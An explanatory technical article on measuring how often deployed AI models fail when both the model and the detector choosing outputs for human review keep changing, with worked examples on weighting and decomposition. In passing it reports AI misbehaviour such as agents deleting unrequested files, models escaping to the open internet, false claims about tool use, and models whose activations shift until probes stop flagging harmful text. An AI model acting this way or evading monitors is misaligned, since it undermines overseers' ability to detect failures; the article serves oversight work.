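# Separating changes in a monitored model's outputs from changes in the detector that selects them for review

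## The monitored model, the detector and the reviewed sample

AI developers monitor models already in use, mainly to learn how often they fail. For example, a chatbot may invent a fact, or a coding agent may delete files that nobody asked it to touch. A popular model produces more than any staff could read, so the developer uses a second, automatic system to pick out suspicious outputs and send them to human experts. The developer then estimates the failure rate from the cases the experts have read. These estimates are hard to compare over time because the developer keeps changing both the model and the automatic system. If the experts confirm fewer failures in June than in May, the model may have improved or the automatic system may have started sending them different cases, and quite often both have happened.

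The *monitored model* is the AI model whose outputs the developer watches. The *detector* is the classifier or other automatic rule that scores those outputs and flags some of them for review. A *violation* is an output that an expert reviewer judges to be a failure of the kind in question, and *prevalence* is the share of all outputs in a period that are violations. The developer wants to know the prevalence but must estimate it from reviewed cases, many of which the detector selected.

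### From output to reviewer

A detector gives each text a score. One kind, the linear probe, needs little extra computation because it uses internal values that the monitored model already computes as it processes text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built a probe that gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score between 0 and 1, keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and uses the highest value of that average as the score for the whole text. They trained it on prompts, half of which sought help with biological weapons, but the same calculation works on outputs. The detector flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A developer can also chain two detectors, so that the first discards plainly harmless traffic and the second, which needs more computation, judges the rest.

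The choice of threshold depends largely on the budget for review. A lower threshold catches more violations but also sends reviewers more harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues compared their detectors at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, which for a million harmless outputs means 1,000 to 100,000 false alarms. If the same traffic contains only one or two thousand violations, harmless outputs will outnumber violations among those flagged at most rates in that range.

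A developer who reviewed only flagged outputs would learn nothing about the violations that the detector misses. A *random baseline sample* addresses this by sending outputs to review at a known rate, whatever the detector's score. Since the experts already read the flagged outputs, in practice this adds a small random share of the unflagged ones. The detector version, the threshold and the sampling rates make up the *selection rule*, which determines which outputs get reviewed.

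According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of a report by the AI developer Anthropic, the company's sampling begins before any detector runs. The monitor covers every extended-thinking completion from common agent scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools), 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents, and 0.02% of traffic outside the listed types. A second stage then filters out false positives and passes about 50 trajectories (records of agent runs) to researchers each week.

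### Scarce reviewers and rare violations

Fifty a week is few, but experts read slowly because the judgements are hard. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at the driverless-car company Waymo, where machine-learning models choose which simulated driving events people will review. In its running example, a reviewer has to decide whether the car caused a traffic jam or was only stuck in it. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be a clinician deciding whether a reply reinforced a user's delusion. Such conversations are also rare. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that around 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and only some of the replies to them will be violations.

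Other failures are more common, though still rare. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's model GPT-5.4. The rates ranged from about 2 per 100,000 turns, for reasoning that mentions being in a test, to 322 per 100,000 for fabricated facts. Another AI model was the *grader*, the person or model that decides whether a reviewed output is a violation. A detector only selects outputs for review. Model graders help with the shortage of human reviewers, but they also make errors, so somebody has to check their labels.

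In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules, Liu (2019) suggests that an estimate needs roughly 100 confirmed violations to keep its relative error within 20%. Finding that many in a plain random sample would take some 31,000 reviews at the GPT-5.4 rate for fabricated facts, or twelve years at 50 reviews a week. At the lowest of the 20 rates, it would take about 4.5 million reviews. Liu's uniform samples for the rarer YouTube policies usually contained no violations.

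Developers use detectors to choose which outputs people review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an extreme case, in which Anthropic searched its records for models that had reached the open internet. It scanned 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found four incidents.

### Model and detector both change

Williams and colleagues drew their data from four successive versions of one model line, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in service between August 2025 and March 2026. Behaviour changed considerably between versions. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, false statements about tool use rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 turns, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18. The team sampled conversations uniformly and applied the same graders to both versions, so a change of detector cannot explain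 these differences. A model can also change without being renamed. OpenAI estimated that one update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%.

Detectors change as well. Anthropic (2025) states in its Transparency Hub that it regularly updates its classifiers in response to how people use its models. Sometimes the model and the detector change at the same time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company launched the model Claude Opus 4 together with new classifiers, planned to move those classifiers onto more capable underlying models, and aimed to patch newly discovered ways around them within days to weeks. By January 2026 the classifiers had a successor, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it had a much lower refusal rate. These classifiers block text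 in real time, so they are better evidence of how fast detectors change than of how a review queue fills up. Models and detectors can also change at the same time before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company had resumed most reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on unreleased models while some of the training environments still needed an updated version of the classifier that monitors them.

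YouTube's statisticians encountered this problem years earlier. Liu notes that when an analyst combines several days of reviews, the version of the classifier that chose the videos may differ from day to day.

### Notation and weighting

The symbol o denotes a single output, and y(o) is 1 if o is a violation and 0 if it is not. P_t is the distribution of outputs in period t, meaning how often each possible output occurs. It depends on both the monitored model and what users ask of it. Prevalence in period t is the mean of y(o) under P_t.

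The *inclusion probability* s_v(o) is the chance that output o is reviewed under selection rule v. Retraining the model changes P_t, whereas changing the detector, threshold or sampling rate changes s_v. The separate subscripts t and v make it possible to state whether P_t or s_v has changed.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs. The detector flags 20, and experts read all 20 and confirm 8 violations. They also read a random 98 of the other 980 and find 1 violation. The raw rate among reviewed outputs is 9 out of 118, or 7.6%, which is far too high because the experts read every flagged output but only a tenth of the rest. Leipus (2026) remarks in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* that raw rates from such samples can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

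*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for this by counting each reviewed output as one divided by its inclusion probability. The 8 flagged violations had a probability of 1 and count once each. The violation from the random tenth had a probability of 0.1 and counts as ten, since about nine others like it presumably went unread. The estimate is 8 + 10 = 18 violations, a prevalence of 1.8%. In symbols:

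estimated violations in period t = sum of y(o) / s_v(o) over all reviewed outputs

Dividing the weighted total by the number of outputs in the period gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of prevalence. An output with inclusion probability 0.1 enters the sample one time in ten and counts as ten when it does, so on average it counts once. A poor detector makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. Chen and colleagues, for example, treat the models that set their sampling probabilities as black boxes.

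The method requires every output that might be a violation to have an inclusion probability above zero. If some violations have no chance of review, weighting the others cannot account for them. Chen and colleagues assume that their automatic screen catches every real incident, but add in a footnote that anyone who doubts this should give the unscreened events some chance of review too. Liu does so by mixing the detector-guided sample with draws from the whole population, which also limits how large the weights can be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case where such a gap occurred. A setting meant for internal use had switched off logging along with blocking, so the traffic that the filters flagged never reached any review queue. Anthropic had to run another model over every human turn in the raw transcripts.

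The analyst also has to know each output's inclusion probability, which is its chance of being reviewed. When selection happens in stages, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the stages. At Waymo, the chance that a stretch of driving reaches a reviewer is the chance that it is simulated times the chance that it is then reviewed. The lowest band of Anthropic's monitoring has a coverage rate of 0.02%, so an output's inclusion probability there is at most 0.0002, and each violation found would represent at least 5,000 violations. The coverage table that rud.is reproduces marks that rate "inconsistent", so the rate is a poor basis for such a large weight.

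Unfinished reviews cause a similar problem. Liu warns that if violations take longer to confirm than harmless cases, an analyst who drops the pending cases will underestimate prevalence, and the estimator cannot correct the error. He advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

### The two-month example

Suppose a developer's monitored model produces 1,000,000 outputs a month, and its violations are of two types, X and Y. In month one, the *old model* produces 2,000 violations, 1,000 of each type. The developer then retrains it, and in month two the *new model* produces 1,000 violations, 200 of type X and 800 of type Y. The prevalence of violations falls from 0.2% to 0.1%.

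The detector changes at the same moment. The *old detector*, used in month one, flags 90% of X violations but only 10% of Y violations. The *new detector* flags 90% of both, including every violation that the old one flags. Each month, the detector in use flags 10,000 outputs, most of them harmless. Experts review all of these plus a random 1% of the unflagged outputs, and they make no mistakes.

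| | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Model and detector | both old | both new |
| True violations | 1,000 X + 1,000 Y = 2,000 | 200 X + 800 Y = 1,000 |
| Violations among the 10,000 flagged outputs | 900 X + 100 Y = 1,000 | 180 X + 720 Y = 900 |
| Violations left among the 990,000 unflagged outputs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Violations expected in the 9,900 unflagged outputs reviewed | 10 | 1 |
| Weighted estimate, on average | 1,000 + 10 × 100 = 2,000 | 900 + 1 × 100 = 1,000 |

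The model's violations halved, but confirmed violations among flagged outputs fell only from 1,000 to 900, which on its own would suggest an improvement of a tenth. The better detector masked most of the improvement because it caught Y violations that the previous one had missed. Working out how much each change contributed to the fall requires care. The raw rate among all reviewed outputs is no more useful, since it fell from 5.1% to 4.5% and both figures are many times higher than the model's actual violation rate.

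Weighting each month separately, using that month's inclusion probabilities, recovers the true counts of 2,000 and 1,000 violations on average. Pooling the two months with the same weights would also require assuming that the outputs had not changed. Even the separate estimates vary around the true counts, because each violation in the random 1% sample counts as 100. The standard deviation is about 315 violations in month one, when the old detector leaves half of that month's violations to the random sample, and about 100 in month two. In a month like the second, the detector leaves so few violations that the random sample would contain none more than a third of the time, and the estimate would then be 900.

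## Change in outputs, change in selection, and their interaction

In the two-month example, experts confirmed 1,000 violations among the flagged outputs in month one and 900 in month two. Social media companies publish similar counts of the posts they take down. Wei, Zufall and Jia point out in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that such counts don't separate the possible causes of a change. If a platform takes down more hate speech than it did last year, users may have posted more of it, the platform may have moderated more, or it may have changed its policy.

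The number of confirmed violations is the number of outputs times the prevalence of violations times the detector's recall, which is the share of violations it flags. A change in any of these three factors changes the count. In month one the count was 1,000,000 × 0.2% × 50% = 1,000, and in month two it was 1,000,000 × 0.1% × 90% = 900.

### Four pairings of model and detector

To separate the causes, it helps to ask how many violations each detector would flag in each model's outputs. The old detector flags 90% of X violations and 10% of Y violations, and the new one flags 90% of both, which gives four numbers:

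| Violations flagged | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (1,000 X, 1,000 Y) | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| New model (200 X, 800 Y) | 260 | 900 |

The developer observed only the 1,000 and the 900. The other two describe pairings that never ran in service.

Let F(m, d) be the number of violations that detector d flags among the outputs of model m. The output change is the difference between models for a fixed detector, F(new, d) − F(old, d). It is −740 with the old detector and −900 with the new one. The selection change is the difference between detectors for a fixed model, F(m, new) − F(m, old). It is +800 on the old model's outputs and +640 on the new model's. The interaction is the amount by which either of these effects depends on the other factor:

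interaction = F(new, new) − F(new, old) − F(old, new) + F(old, old) = 900 − 260 − 1,800 + 1,000 = −160

In this example, the interaction comes entirely from Y violations. The new detector's catch rate for them is 80 percentage points higher, and the new model produces 200 fewer of them, so switching detectors adds 160 fewer detections on the new model's outputs than it would have on the old model's. X violations contribute nothing to the interaction because both detectors catch the same share of them.

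An interaction in counts can arise even when each detector works equally well on both models. If the old detector had caught half of each model's violations, the bottom-left number would be 500 and the interaction would be −400, because the new model has half as many violations for the better detector to find. The old detector actually catches half of the old model's violations but only 26% of the new model's, so the bottom-left number is 260 and the interaction is −160.

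Ratios remove the effect of volume. The new detector flags 1.8 times as many violations as the old one in the old model's outputs, and about 3.5 times as many in the new model's. The ratios would be equal if each detector caught the same share of both models' violations. To judge whether a detector suits a particular model, a developer should therefore compare shares or ratios. The −160 is useful only for accounting for the change in the count.

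### Dividing up the fall of 100

There are several ways to split the fall from 1,000 to 900, and they all add up:

| Method | Credited to the detector | Credited to the model | Left as interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the detector first | +800 | −900 | none |
| Change the model first | +640 | −740 | none |
| Average the two orders | +720 | −820 | none |
| Keep the interaction apart | +800 | −740 | −160 |

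Demographers faced the same choice when comparing death rates. One city may have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a difference between composition (here, the mix of ages) and specific rates (the death rate at each age). *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes two versions of it. The two-component version multiplies each difference in composition by the average of the two groups' rates, and each difference in rates by the average of the two compositions. The three-component version reports the interaction separately.

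Kitagawa's method applies directly, with violation types in place of age groups and the detectors' catch rates in place of death rates. The model's share is −800 × 0.9 for type X plus −200 × 0.5 for type Y, or −820. The detector's share is the average number of Y violations, 900, times the 0.8 rise in their catch rate, or +720. These are the averages in the table.

In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca, unaware of Kitagawa's work, published a regression version of her method to study wage gaps. It splits a difference in average wages into a part due to workers' characteristics, such as education, and a part due to what employers pay for those characteristics. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression version, for yes-or-no outcomes and categorical explanatory variables. The regression version also accepts numerical variables, so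 a developer could use it to adjust for conversation length, for example.

Neither method removes the dependence on order. Biewen (2012) proves in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* that a step-by-step split gives the same answer in every order only if all the interactions are zero. A 2013 revision of the paper gives an example from East Germany after reunification, when unemployment rose and the income gap between people with and without jobs widened. Adding the higher unemployment to the incomes of 1990 barely changes the income distribution, because the two groups still had similar incomes, but adding it to the income structure of a few years later changes the distribution greatly.

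Averaging over all orders gives each factor its Shapley value, a game-theory formula for dividing what a group of players earns together. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) make the best case that this averaging is more than a convention. In *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, they state that no other method has all four of these properties: the parts add up to the total, the order of the factors doesn't matter, a factor that never changes the result gets zero, and the parts behave linearly when analysts rescale or combine outcomes. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) applies the same formula to a mechanism and its inputs when both have changed, which closely matches the case of a detector and the outputs it scores.

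*A Decomposition Method Based on a Model of Continuous Change* (Horiuchi, Wilmoth and Pletcher, 2008) also produces a split without an interaction term, by assuming that the factors change continuously. If the catch rates and violation counts in the example moved from their old values to their new ones at constant rates over the same period, adding up the small changes would again give +720 and −820. But a developer replaces a model or a detector in one step, so the path between the old and new values is hypothetical.

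These arguments derive the average from certain assumptions, but they don't show that a developer should want a split with no interaction term. Biewen compares the usual practice to asking what percentage each of two people contributed to a result that neither could have achieved alone. The 2013 revision adds the more practical objection that the Shapley shares can depend on how finely the analyst divides the factors. If a developer lists a retrained detector and a lower threshold as two changes instead of one, the share credited to the model may change even though every count stays the same.

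Averaging can also hide a disagreement about a component's sign. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, compared hospital death rates of men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care data. With linear regression, switching the reference group reversed the sign of at least one component in 27 subsets, though the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two. With TabPFN, a pretrained transformer, signs reversed in 76 subsets, significantly in 19. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting the results with each group as the reference.

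Such a reversal would occur in the running example if the new model made 2,000 Y violations instead of 800. Total violations would then rise from 2,000 for the old model to 2,200 for the new one. The old detector would flag 380 of the new model's violations, down from 1,000 for the old model, and the new detector would flag 1,980, up from 1,800. The average of these changes, −620 and +180, is −220, so a report that gave only the average would suggest that the model had improved when it had become worse.

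Publishing all four counts is therefore safest, since readers can compute any of the splits from them. A developer who reports the interaction separately should also state which pairing the changes are measured from. Giesecke and Jann, in *Decomposition methods*, write the three-part split from each group's point of view, and the interaction term changes sign between the two versions. The example's split is +800, −740 and −160 when measured from the old pairing, and +640, −900 and +160 when measured from the new one.

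### Changes in prompts and in the grader

The row labels in the table leave out users' prompts, which also shape the distribution of outputs in period t:

P_t(o) = sum over prompts x of Q_t(x) × M(o | x)

where Q_t(x) is how often users send prompt x in that period, and M(o | x) is the chance that the model responds with output o. Retraining changes M, while a school holiday or a news event changes Q_t. In either case the outputs differ whatever the detector does, so both count as output change, but only a change in M is evidence about the new model. Suppose that in month two users sent a fifth as many of the prompts that provoke X violations. The old model would then also have produced about 200 of them, and retraining would deserve no credit for the drop in X.

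Adding prompts as a third factor raises the number of combinations from four to eight. Biewen's formula extends to this case and gives an effect for each factor alone, an interaction for each of the three pairs, and one three-way interaction. The three-way interaction is hard to interpret. *A new method to attribute differences in total deaths between groups*, which attributes a difference in deaths to population size, age structure and death rates, divides the three-way term equally but says little theory supports this. The developer can fill in some of the missing combinations by replaying old prompts through the new model.

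A change in the grader can also change the confirmed count. If reviewers receive new guidelines, for example, y(o), the verdict on an output, may change even though every output and inclusion probability stays the same. If the guidelines reclassified half of the Y violations as acceptable, month two's confirmed count would fall from 900 to 540. Weighting can't correct for this because the weights depend only on how outputs were selected. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) calls this kind of change concept drift. The direct check is to have the new grader judge some cases that the old one already judged.

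### A new mix of outputs, or a new meaning for the score

Even when the prompts, grader and detector stay the same, retraining the model can make an estimate wrong in more than one way. The model may produce familiar kinds of output in new proportions, or it may produce outputs for which the detector's score no longer means what it did. Wu and Resnick's framework is useful because it makes explicit what an analyst carries over from an old period to a new one.

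The framework has two phases. In the calibration phase, people label a sample from a base period, and the analyst uses the labels to estimate how scores relate to violations. In the extrapolation phase, the analyst has scores from a new period but no new labels, and so must assume that some part of this relationship stayed the same. One option is to assume a *stable calibration curve*, which means that outputs with a given score are violations as often as before. The other is to assume *stable class-conditional densities*, which means that the distribution of scores among violations hasn't changed, and neither has the distribution among harmless outputs.

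Wu and Resnick connect the choice of what to assume stable to the direction of causation. If the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, then the distribution of scores within each class should be stable. If people assign the label by judging the features, as readers judge whether a comment is toxic, then outputs with the same features should keep the same label. Expert review of AI outputs seems closer to the second case. Even then, the calibration curve can change, because outputs with different features can receive the same score, and their proportions can change.

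Suppose that, in the running example, the developer had kept the old detector in month two and it had gone on flagging harmless outputs at the same rate. It would have flagged about 9,270 of the new model's outputs, of which 260 were violations. The share of flagged outputs that are violations would have fallen from 10% to 2.8%, so the calibration curve was not stable. The share of violations that the detector flags would have fallen from 50% to 26%, so the scores within the class of violations were not stable either. The true number of violations was 1,000. Without new labels, an analyst who assumed a stable calibration curve would have estimated about 1,930, and one who assumed stable class-conditional densities would have estimated about 510.

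According to Wu and Resnick, assuming a stable calibration curve dampens an observed change in scores, and assuming stable class-conditional densities amplifies it. The size of the error depends heavily on the detector's quality. In one of their simulations, the true share of positives rose from 20% in the base period to 60%, while the distribution of scores within each class stayed stable. An analyst who wrongly assumed a stable calibration curve estimated 53% with a strong classifier and 24% with a weak one. In another simulation, the calibration curve was stable and the true share was 33%, but an analyst who wrongly assumed stable class-conditional densities estimated 98% with a weak classifier.

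In the running example, only the numbers of X and Y violations changed. This change looks like a new relation between score and violation because the score combines the two types, but an analyst who estimated X and Y separately would find both catch rates unchanged. If the new model instead wrote its invented facts in a more convincing style, for example, and the detector therefore scored them lower, the catch rate within a type would fall, and separating the types would no longer help.

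Wu and Resnick admit that they can offer only limited guidance on which assumption suits a real case. They suggest labelling a second sample, from one of the new periods, to see what stayed stable. They also suggest running two independent classifiers and preferring the assumption under which both give similar estimates.

Wu and Resnick encountered a change of detector in their own data. They were estimating the weekly share of toxic comments about news on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in 2022, using scores from Perspective API, a toxicity classifier. They found that in May 2022 the classifier began to give many comments much lower scores. Estimates that treated the raw scores as probabilities dropped at once on all three platforms. When Wu and Resnick fitted a separate calibration curve for each version of the classifier and assumed that each curve stayed stable, the estimates rose slightly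 on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter. They thought it unlikely that the comments themselves had gone through a major, lasting change in the same week, so they attributed the drop to the classifier.

### When logs cannot separate the effects

A developer might hope that a long enough record of monthly counts would settle how much each change contributed. It won't if every model ships with its own detector. Let M be 1 in months with the new model and 0 otherwise, let D be the same for the new detector, and suppose that the effects simply add:

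violations flagged = a + b × M + c × D

If the model and the detector always change together, M and D are equal in every row of the log. The data then determine only the sum b + c, which is −100. A model effect of −900 with a detector effect of +800 fits the data as well as a model effect of −100 with no detector effect. Two years of such data would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate the two effects. Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 together with new classifiers is the kind of release that creates this problem.

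The count for one more pairing of model and detector is enough to determine b and c, provided that the effects are additive. If the developer knows that the new detector would have flagged 1,800 violations in the old model's outputs, then c is +800 and b is −900. If the developer instead knows that the old detector would have flagged 260 in the new model's outputs, then b is −740 and c is +640. Either set of three counts fits the additive formula exactly, so the developer cannot tell from either one that the formula is wrong. With the first set, the formula predicts 100 violations for the missing pairing, but the true count is 260. With the second, it predicts 1,640, but the true count is 1,800. Both predictions are too low by 160, the size of the interaction, and the developer can discover this only by obtaining the fourth count.

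Extra pairings need not take much work. The developer can run both detectors over the same outputs for a while, or release the model a few weeks before the detector, although users' prompts may change in the meantime. Since the new detector in the example flags everything the old one flags, the developer can get the 260 by running the old detector over the 900 violations experts have already confirmed. The 1,800 takes more work, since someone has to score the old model's stored outputs with the new detector and experts have to read whatever it newly flags.

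Small counts also make the interaction hard to detect. The new detector finds 640 extra violations in one model's outputs and 800 in the other's, so the interaction is −160. If violations occur independently of each other, that difference has a standard deviation of about 38, which makes it unlikely to be chance. With a tenth of the traffic, the interaction would be −16 with a standard deviation of 12, which could easily be chance.

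### Hard cases

The definitions are easiest to apply when only the detector's threshold changes. If the developer lowers the threshold without changing how outputs are scored, the detector flags more of the same outputs, which is a selection change. If the developer has logged the scores, it can count the flags at any threshold without rerunning anything. The output and selection changes can still interact, because the two models may have different numbers of violations with scores between the old threshold and the new one.

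Many teams, however, set the cutoff by budget and flag, for example, the 10,000 highest-scoring outputs each month. If a retrained model produces more high-scoring harmless text, the cutoff rises and some outputs that would have reached reviewers no longer do. Retraining has therefore changed which outputs are selected, even though the detector is the same. The remedy is to record each month's cutoff score and treat it as part of the selection rule.

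#### Detectors that read the model's activations

The linear probes described earlier take the monitored model's internal values, known as activations, as input. Cunningham and colleagues also built detectors by retraining only the final layers of the monitored model, so these detectors share most of their computation with it. With either design, "new model, old detector" could mean either applying the old probe or retrained layers to the new model's activations, or feeding the new model's text to a stored copy of the old model and applying them there.

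The inclusion probability s_v(o) has to be a function of the output, and a probe alone doesn't define one because its score also depends on the network it reads. The detector is therefore the probe together with that network, so retraining the monitored model changes the detector even if the probe's parameters stay the same. A developer can measure the effect by passing the same stored texts through the old and retrained models and comparing what the unchanged probe flags.

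The size of the effect is unsettled. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models for tasks such as detecting harmful requests and personal data, then tested the frozen probes after twelve kinds of model update. AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. After fine-tuning, it fell by that much in 43% to 54% of tests. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the information was still in the model but represented differently.

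Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage. Probes trained on four base models to recognise unsafe requests had almost the same AUC on models later built from those base models, with changes between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set. This was despite a rotation of 17 to 35 degrees in the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts.

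The difference may partly come from where in the text the probe reads. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for authorship carried over well from base models to their trained successors within the text itself but only partly at the last position. Duan's main tests read the last position of a prompt in chat format, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text. Reading position can't be the whole explanation, because Duan also tried probes on the models' responses and found similar or larger losses. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a type of probe designed to be moved between models. These probes held up better after updates than standard ones but still failed on some tasks and models.

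AUC is also the wrong measure for estimating prevalence, because it depends only on how outputs rank. If retraining raised every score by the same amount, AUC would stay the same, but the number of outputs above a fixed cutoff could double. AUC can also change little when detection gets much worse at the false-positive rates where detectors operate. In Duan's results for the probe for high-stakes situations, AUC fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of almost 12 percentage points. A probe that still ranks outputs well after an update may therefore send a different set of cases to reviewers.

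#### Flagged cases that train the next model

Developers also train the next model on violations that the detector found, so the choice of detector in one month affects the model's outputs in the next. The four counts are still correct, but they are no longer enough to answer every causal question. If the developer had introduced the new detector a few months earlier, it would have supplied many more Y violations for training, and the resulting model would have been different from any in the table.

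*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes an alternative to averaging for factors with a known causal order, which is to change each factor after its causes have changed and before its effects have. If a new detector came first and its flags shaped the new model, that order gives +800 for the detector and −900 for the model, and there is no particular reason to average over both orders. Some of the −900 is still an indirect effect of the detector, and separating that part would require a model trained without the new detector's flags. The model and detector are even more closely connected when a developer trains the model directly on the detector's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that the model's activations can then shift until a frozen probe no longer flags harmful text.

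The running example looks like a case of this feedback. The old detector caught nearly all X violations but few Y violations. The new model makes 80% fewer X violations but only 20% fewer Y violations, as one would expect if the developer had trained it on what the old detector flagged. If the developer kept the old detector to have a consistent series, flagged violations would fall by 74%, from 1,000 to 260, while the true number fell by half.

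## Why pooled reweighting assumes one fixed population

At the end of month two, the developer in the running example has an unbiased estimate of 1,000 violations with a standard error of 99.5. Reading more unflagged outputs would make the estimate more precise, but that takes expert time, and the developer already has 19,900 reviewed outputs from month one. The developer could combine these with the month-two reviews to get a *pooled estimate*, a single figure computed from the reviewed cases of several periods.

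Inverse-probability weighting corrects pooled samples for the change of detector but not for the change in the model's outputs. An inclusion probability is the probability that an output is reviewed once the model has produced it, so it contains no information about how often the model produces such outputs.

### The premises

The *target population* is the set of outputs that an estimate is meant to describe, which here means the new model's outputs in month two. The case for pooling rests on four premises:

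1. The developer knows the inclusion probabilities of the reviewed outputs.
2. Every output that might be a violation had some chance of review.
3. A verdict of "violation" means the same thing in every period.
4. Every period's outputs come from one population, so that P_1 = P_2 = … = P.

The developer can address the first three premises by logging the selection rule, keeping a random baseline sample and having old cases judged again under new guidelines. The fourth, however, concerns the monitored model and its users. Developers retrain a model to change its outputs, so successful retraining makes this premise false.

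To see where each premise matters, let s_t(o) be the inclusion probability of output o under the selection rule of period t, let N be the number of outputs per period, and let T be the number of periods. *Simple pooling* weights each case by its own period's probability and then averages the periods:

simple pooled estimate = (1/T) × sum over periods t of [sum of y(o) / s_t(o) over outputs reviewed in period t]

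In period t, output o occurs N × P_t(o) times on average, and experts review a share s_t(o) of those occurrences. The expected value of the part in square brackets is therefore

N × sum over o of P_t(o) × s_t(o) × y(o) / s_t(o) = N × sum over o of P_t(o) × y(o)

If the inclusion probabilities are known and above zero, they cancel, leaving the true number of violations in period t. The argument needs the fourth premise only when the analyst averages the T results and presents the average as the current number. If P_t is the same in every period, all T numbers equal their average, but otherwise the analyst has averaged different numbers.

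### The balance heuristic

Simple pooling makes poor use of the data even when all four premises hold. A Y violation that the old detector misses and the new one flags counts as 100 violations if it turns up in month one's random sample. But in month two the experts read every violation of that kind, so the developer has a complete count and gains little from month one's rough estimate.

The *balance heuristic* avoids this by dividing each case by its combined probability of review under all the selection rules:

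balance estimate = sum of y(o) / [s_1(o) + … + s_T(o)] over all reviewed outputs from all periods

The Y violation from month one now counts as 1 / (0.01 + 1), or about 0.99, instead of 100. This method comes from computer graphics. A program that renders an image averages the light arriving along a huge number of paths, and no single way of choosing paths at random works well for every surface and lamp. In *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering*, Veach and Guibas (1995) showed how to draw samples from several distributions, each suited to a different part of the calculation, and combine them without bias. Statisticians call this multiple importance sampling. The scene stays the same while the program switches between sampling techniques, so in graphics the fourth premise holds automatically.

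Survey statisticians have a similar method, which also combines samples from the same population. *Sample Weights & Design Effects*, a guide to the National Longitudinal Surveys (NLS) in the United States, describes how NLS staff combine a general sample with an extra sample of certain groups. A person's weight doesn't depend on which sample the person came from, which makes the weights less variable and the estimates more precise.

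The proof that the balance heuristic is unbiased needs the fourth premise earlier than the proof for simple pooling does. The expected value of the balance estimate is

N × sum over o of y(o) × [s_1(o) × P_1(o) + … + s_T(o) × P_T(o)] / [s_1(o) + … + s_T(o)]

The analyst can take P(o) outside the square brackets only when every P_t(o) equals P(o). The two sums of inclusion probabilities then cancel, leaving N × sum of P(o) × y(o), the true number of violations.

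The method also needs more information than simple pooling, because the analyst must know each confirmed violation's probability of review under every period's rule. In the example, that means running the new detector over about 1,010 confirmed violations from month one and the old detector over about 901 from month two. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) calls a similar requirement very mild, because a company can store the code of its old rules. If the detector reads the monitored model's activations, the developer would have to store the old model too.

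In return, the balance heuristic relaxes the second premise, so an output needs a chance of review under at least one period's rule rather than every period's.

### Which pooled estimate is most precise

Researchers have worked out the statistics of these estimators mainly for off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under some decision rules to estimate how well a different rule would perform. For example, a website might estimate how many clicks a new way of placing advertisements would earn, using logs from months when it placed them in other ways. The rules that produced the logs are called logging policies, or loggers. Reviewing AI outputs fits the same framework. Each output is a situation, the selection rule decides whether to review it, and the rule to evaluate is "review everything". Agarwal and colleagues suggest a similar use, in which the policy decides which search results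 human judges see.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the balance heuristic never has a higher variance than simple pooling. They gave a small example with two loggers, one of which behaves very differently from the rule under evaluation. With one record from each, the variance was 64.27 for simple pooling and 12.43 for the balance heuristic. Discarding the record from the very different logger gave a variance of 4.27, so simple pooling can have a higher variance than using only half the data, even when nothing has drifted.

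They also proposed an estimator that computes a separate estimate for each logger and weights it by its precision. Its variance in the same example was 4.19, slightly better than discarding the record. In their experiments, precision weighting did better than the balance heuristic when the loggers differed greatly, but worse when they were similar.

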